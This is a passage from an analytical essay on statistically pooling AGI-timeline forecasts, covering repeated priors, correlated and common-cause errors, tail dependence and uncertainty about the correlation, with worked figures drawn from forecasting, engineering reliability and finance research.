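Every cell uses sources that give a 20% probability that AGI will not arrive this century, but the pooled probability ranges from 0.4% to 74%. If everyone started at 50%, each source must have found evidence that AGI will arrive, and four separate bodies of such evidence lower the pooled probability to 0.4%. If everyone started at 10%, each source must have found evidence against arrival, and four sources together raise it to 74%.

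*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains this using Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%, because it is further from the 10% base rate that everyone knew beforehand. Pooling independent evidence should usually move the forecast further from that base rate, but by less when the experts' information overlaps.

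Unlike the weather in Phoenix, AGI has no record we can use to estimate how often it fails to arrive. This seems to matter less when the sources are highly dependent, since the answers in the table range only from 16% to 22% at ρ = 0.8.

An even prior has log-odds of zero, so the common mistake of not subtracting the repeated prior doesn't change the result. With a 10% prior, the same mistake gives 0.4% instead of 74%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes that giving each expert less weight protects against both a repeated prior and correlated evidence. With four weights of a quarter, the pooled forecast stays at 20% whatever the prior.

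Even with independent evidence and an even prior, the 0.4% figure depends on a particular model of what the sources know. Lichtendahl and colleagues also consider experts who are learning about an unknown frequency. Suppose each forecaster begins with no idea what fraction of long-predicted technologies fail to arrive within a century, then looks up three and finds that all of them arrived. Each would put the chance that the next one fails to arrive at 1 in 5, or 20%. Pooling four such forecasters leaves the chance at 20% if they all looked up the same three technologies, but lowers it to 1 in 14, or 7%, if they looked up different ones and so have twelve arrivals between them.

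### When the sources fail together

A correlation describes how much of the error is shared but doesn't determine how often the shared error is enormous. Sources that extrapolate the same trend could have modest errors while the trend holds, then all be badly wrong if it breaks.

METR's time horizons are one such trend. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used to develop AI also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of slower growth in computing power. In its model, halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028, AI systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend implies. Systems that complete them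 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown.

The model assumes that AI can't greatly speed up its own development without more computing power, and the experimental evidence for this assumption comes from only two families of language models. AI progress has also been faster since the model was made, so the specific years it forecasts are out of date.

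The same Toby Ord who argues for broad timelines helped to write down a simple way to include the chance that a shared assumption fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the risk is just over one in a million. In general,

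P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

For the AGI pool, give a 10% chance to a common failure, and suppose that if it happens there is a 40% chance that AGI takes more than 48 years. The late tail is then

ρ = 0: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.5%

ρ = 0.5: 0.9 × 5.3% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.7%

The failure adds 4 percentage points to the tail probability in both cases. Those points make up nearly all of the tail at ρ = 0, and the tail probabilities at the two correlations now differ by a factor of two instead of ten.

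The 40% chance of arrival after 48 years assumes a severe failure, such as current methods stalling well short of AGI. If the forecast under that failure were as wide as a single source's, its median would have to be about 36 years, three times the original. Adding Whitfill and colleagues' seven years to the original median of 12 would give only a 20% chance.

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose each of four pumps has a 10% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all four fail once in 10,000 emergencies. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump, all four fail about once in 100. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts the usual share of these common-cause failures at 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher for components that share an environment, a design or maintenance.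 AGI forecasters read the same news and look at the same benchmarks, so the share of their errors that comes from common causes is probably higher too.

### Why bell curves understate joint failure

*Tail dependence* measures whether extreme errors occur together. It depends on the chance that one source's error is beyond a high percentile, such as its 99th, given that another source's error is beyond the same percentile of its own. The errors have tail dependence if this chance approaches a positive number, rather than zero, as the percentile becomes more extreme.

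Errors that jointly follow a bell curve have no tail dependence unless their correlation, ρ, is 1. If one source's error is e standard deviations, the other's expected error is ρ × e, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) around that. The gap between e and ρ × e grows with e while that standard deviation stays the same, so the second source becomes less and less likely to have an error as large as the first's.

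| Error of one source | Chance that the other errs at least as far the same way, ρ = 0.5 | The same, ρ = 0.8 | The same, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28% | 37% | 16% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.003% |

This is why *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) rejects this kind of dependence for studying how one bank's losses spread to the financial system. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that, when dependence is Gaussian, comparing the two errors at different percentiles finds no more tail dependence than comparing them at the same percentile.

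The shape of the shared error matters most. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) studies stocks whose returns combine a market-wide movement with noise of their own. If the market's movements follow a bell curve, a stock and the market have no tail dependence, however extreme the stock's own noise is. If the movements have *power-law* tails, in which extremes become rarer much more slowly, there is generally some tail dependence.

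Suppose two forecasts have a shared error and each also has its own error, all with identical power-law tails. When one forecast's total error is extreme, the cause is nearly always either the shared error or its own error, because it is far rarer for both to be extreme at once. Half the time the cause is the shared error, which makes the other forecast extremely wrong too, so the tail dependence is one half.

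Malevergne and Sornette's predictions fitted the largest losses on US stocks from 1962 to 2000 well, except for the crash of October 1987, which seemed to be an outlier. Even a model with fat tails can apparently miss the worst joint failure.

The mathematical limit matters less for AGI than for finance. Malevergne and Sornette warn that zero tail dependence doesn't make large events independent, and at two standard deviations the table's 12% is still five times the figure for unrelated sources. With the standard deviation used here, an error of three standard deviations would turn 12 years into about 300, which is further than most plans reach. The 10% failure scenario doesn't create tail dependence in the strict sense either, if errors within it follow a bell curve, but it does make the sources miss together by a factor of three or more, which is enough to affect real plans.

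Cooke found weaker dependence in experts' 90% ranges. This is some evidence against assuming too much joint failure, although he could still reject independence for most experts. But his panels answered many separate questions, whereas AGI timeline forecasts all concern one event, so a break in AI trends would affect every forecast.

### Averaging over an uncertain ρ

Someone who doesn't know ρ should calculate the tail for each plausible value and average the results. Giving equal weight to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 puts 5.2% of the probability after 48 years, almost the same as the 5.3% at ρ = 0.5, because the higher probability at 0.8 and the lower one at 0.2 nearly cancel.

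Further out, the differences don't cancel. The probability of arrival after 149 years is 0.01%, 0.16% and 0.58% at the three correlations. The average, 0.25%, is about one and a half times the middle value, because widening the pool can add several times more probability than the small amount narrowing it can remove. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) covers the general case of a bell curve whose standard deviation is uncertain, then adds uncertainty about that uncertainty. Taleb (2012) argues in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* that leaving out any of these layers understates small probabilities.

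The effect is larger when the disagreement between sources sets the scale, because the pool then widens without limit as ρ rises. For the four unequal medians, the probability of arrival after 48 years is 0.9%, 6.7% and 21% at the three correlations. The average is 9.4%, compared with 6.7% at ρ = 0.5. For arrival after 149 years, the average is 3.3%, compared with 0.7% at ρ = 0.5.

Averaging over possible values of ρ also helps readers who find independence plausible. Someone who thinks ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.5 equally likely should give the four identical forecasts a late tail of 2.9%, more than five times the figure for the independent pool.

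### The objection that failure scenarios are arbitrary

A critic can fairly say that the 10% and the 40% are invented, and that other numbers could give almost any tail. Even when engineers have real failures to count, their estimates can depend heavily on the prior. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, discuss a four-component system with 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. The estimated share of failures that would disable all four components is 0.1% under one reasonable prior and 2.5% under another, a variation they call "somewhat alarming".

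But leaving the scenario out gives it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than 2% or 20% given how many of the sources rely on the same few trends. Ord and colleagues add that even crude estimates can change a conclusion. They do for the independent pool, whose late tail would double if a common failure had a probability of only 1.3%. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the tail would take a probability of 15%.

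Troffaes and colleagues address this problem by using a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest results. The table applies the same method to the chance of a common failure and keeps the 40% fixed.

| Chance of a common failure | Late tail, ρ = 0 | Late tail, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 12.2% |

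Breaking the scenario into parts makes the choice less arbitrary. Ord and colleagues separate the chance that a theory is adequate from the chance that a model built on it is adequate. Someone might be 95% sure that AI will keep improving roughly as it has, and 95% sure that, if it does, benchmarks are a fair guide to how close AGI is. Multiplying the two gives about a 90% chance that both assumptions hold, and about a 10% chance that at least one fails.

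A critic could also object that the failure might make AGI early instead of late. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the original figure is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. One obvious way for AGI to arrive earlier than forecast is for AI to speed up its own development without more computing power, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. A 10% chance of such a speedup, with a 40% chance of AGI within three years if it happens, would raise the early tail just as much.

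Double counting is a more serious worry. Someone who chose ρ = 0.5 partly because a shared trend might break has already allowed for some of this failure, so adding the scenario counts that part twice. One solution is to keep the total variance fixed. If a common failure has the single-source width and the median of 36 years, a pool with a 10% chance of it has the same variance as the original when ρ is about 0.3 the rest of the time. The late tail is then 6.9%, compared with 5.3% for the plain bell curve and 8.7% with double counting.
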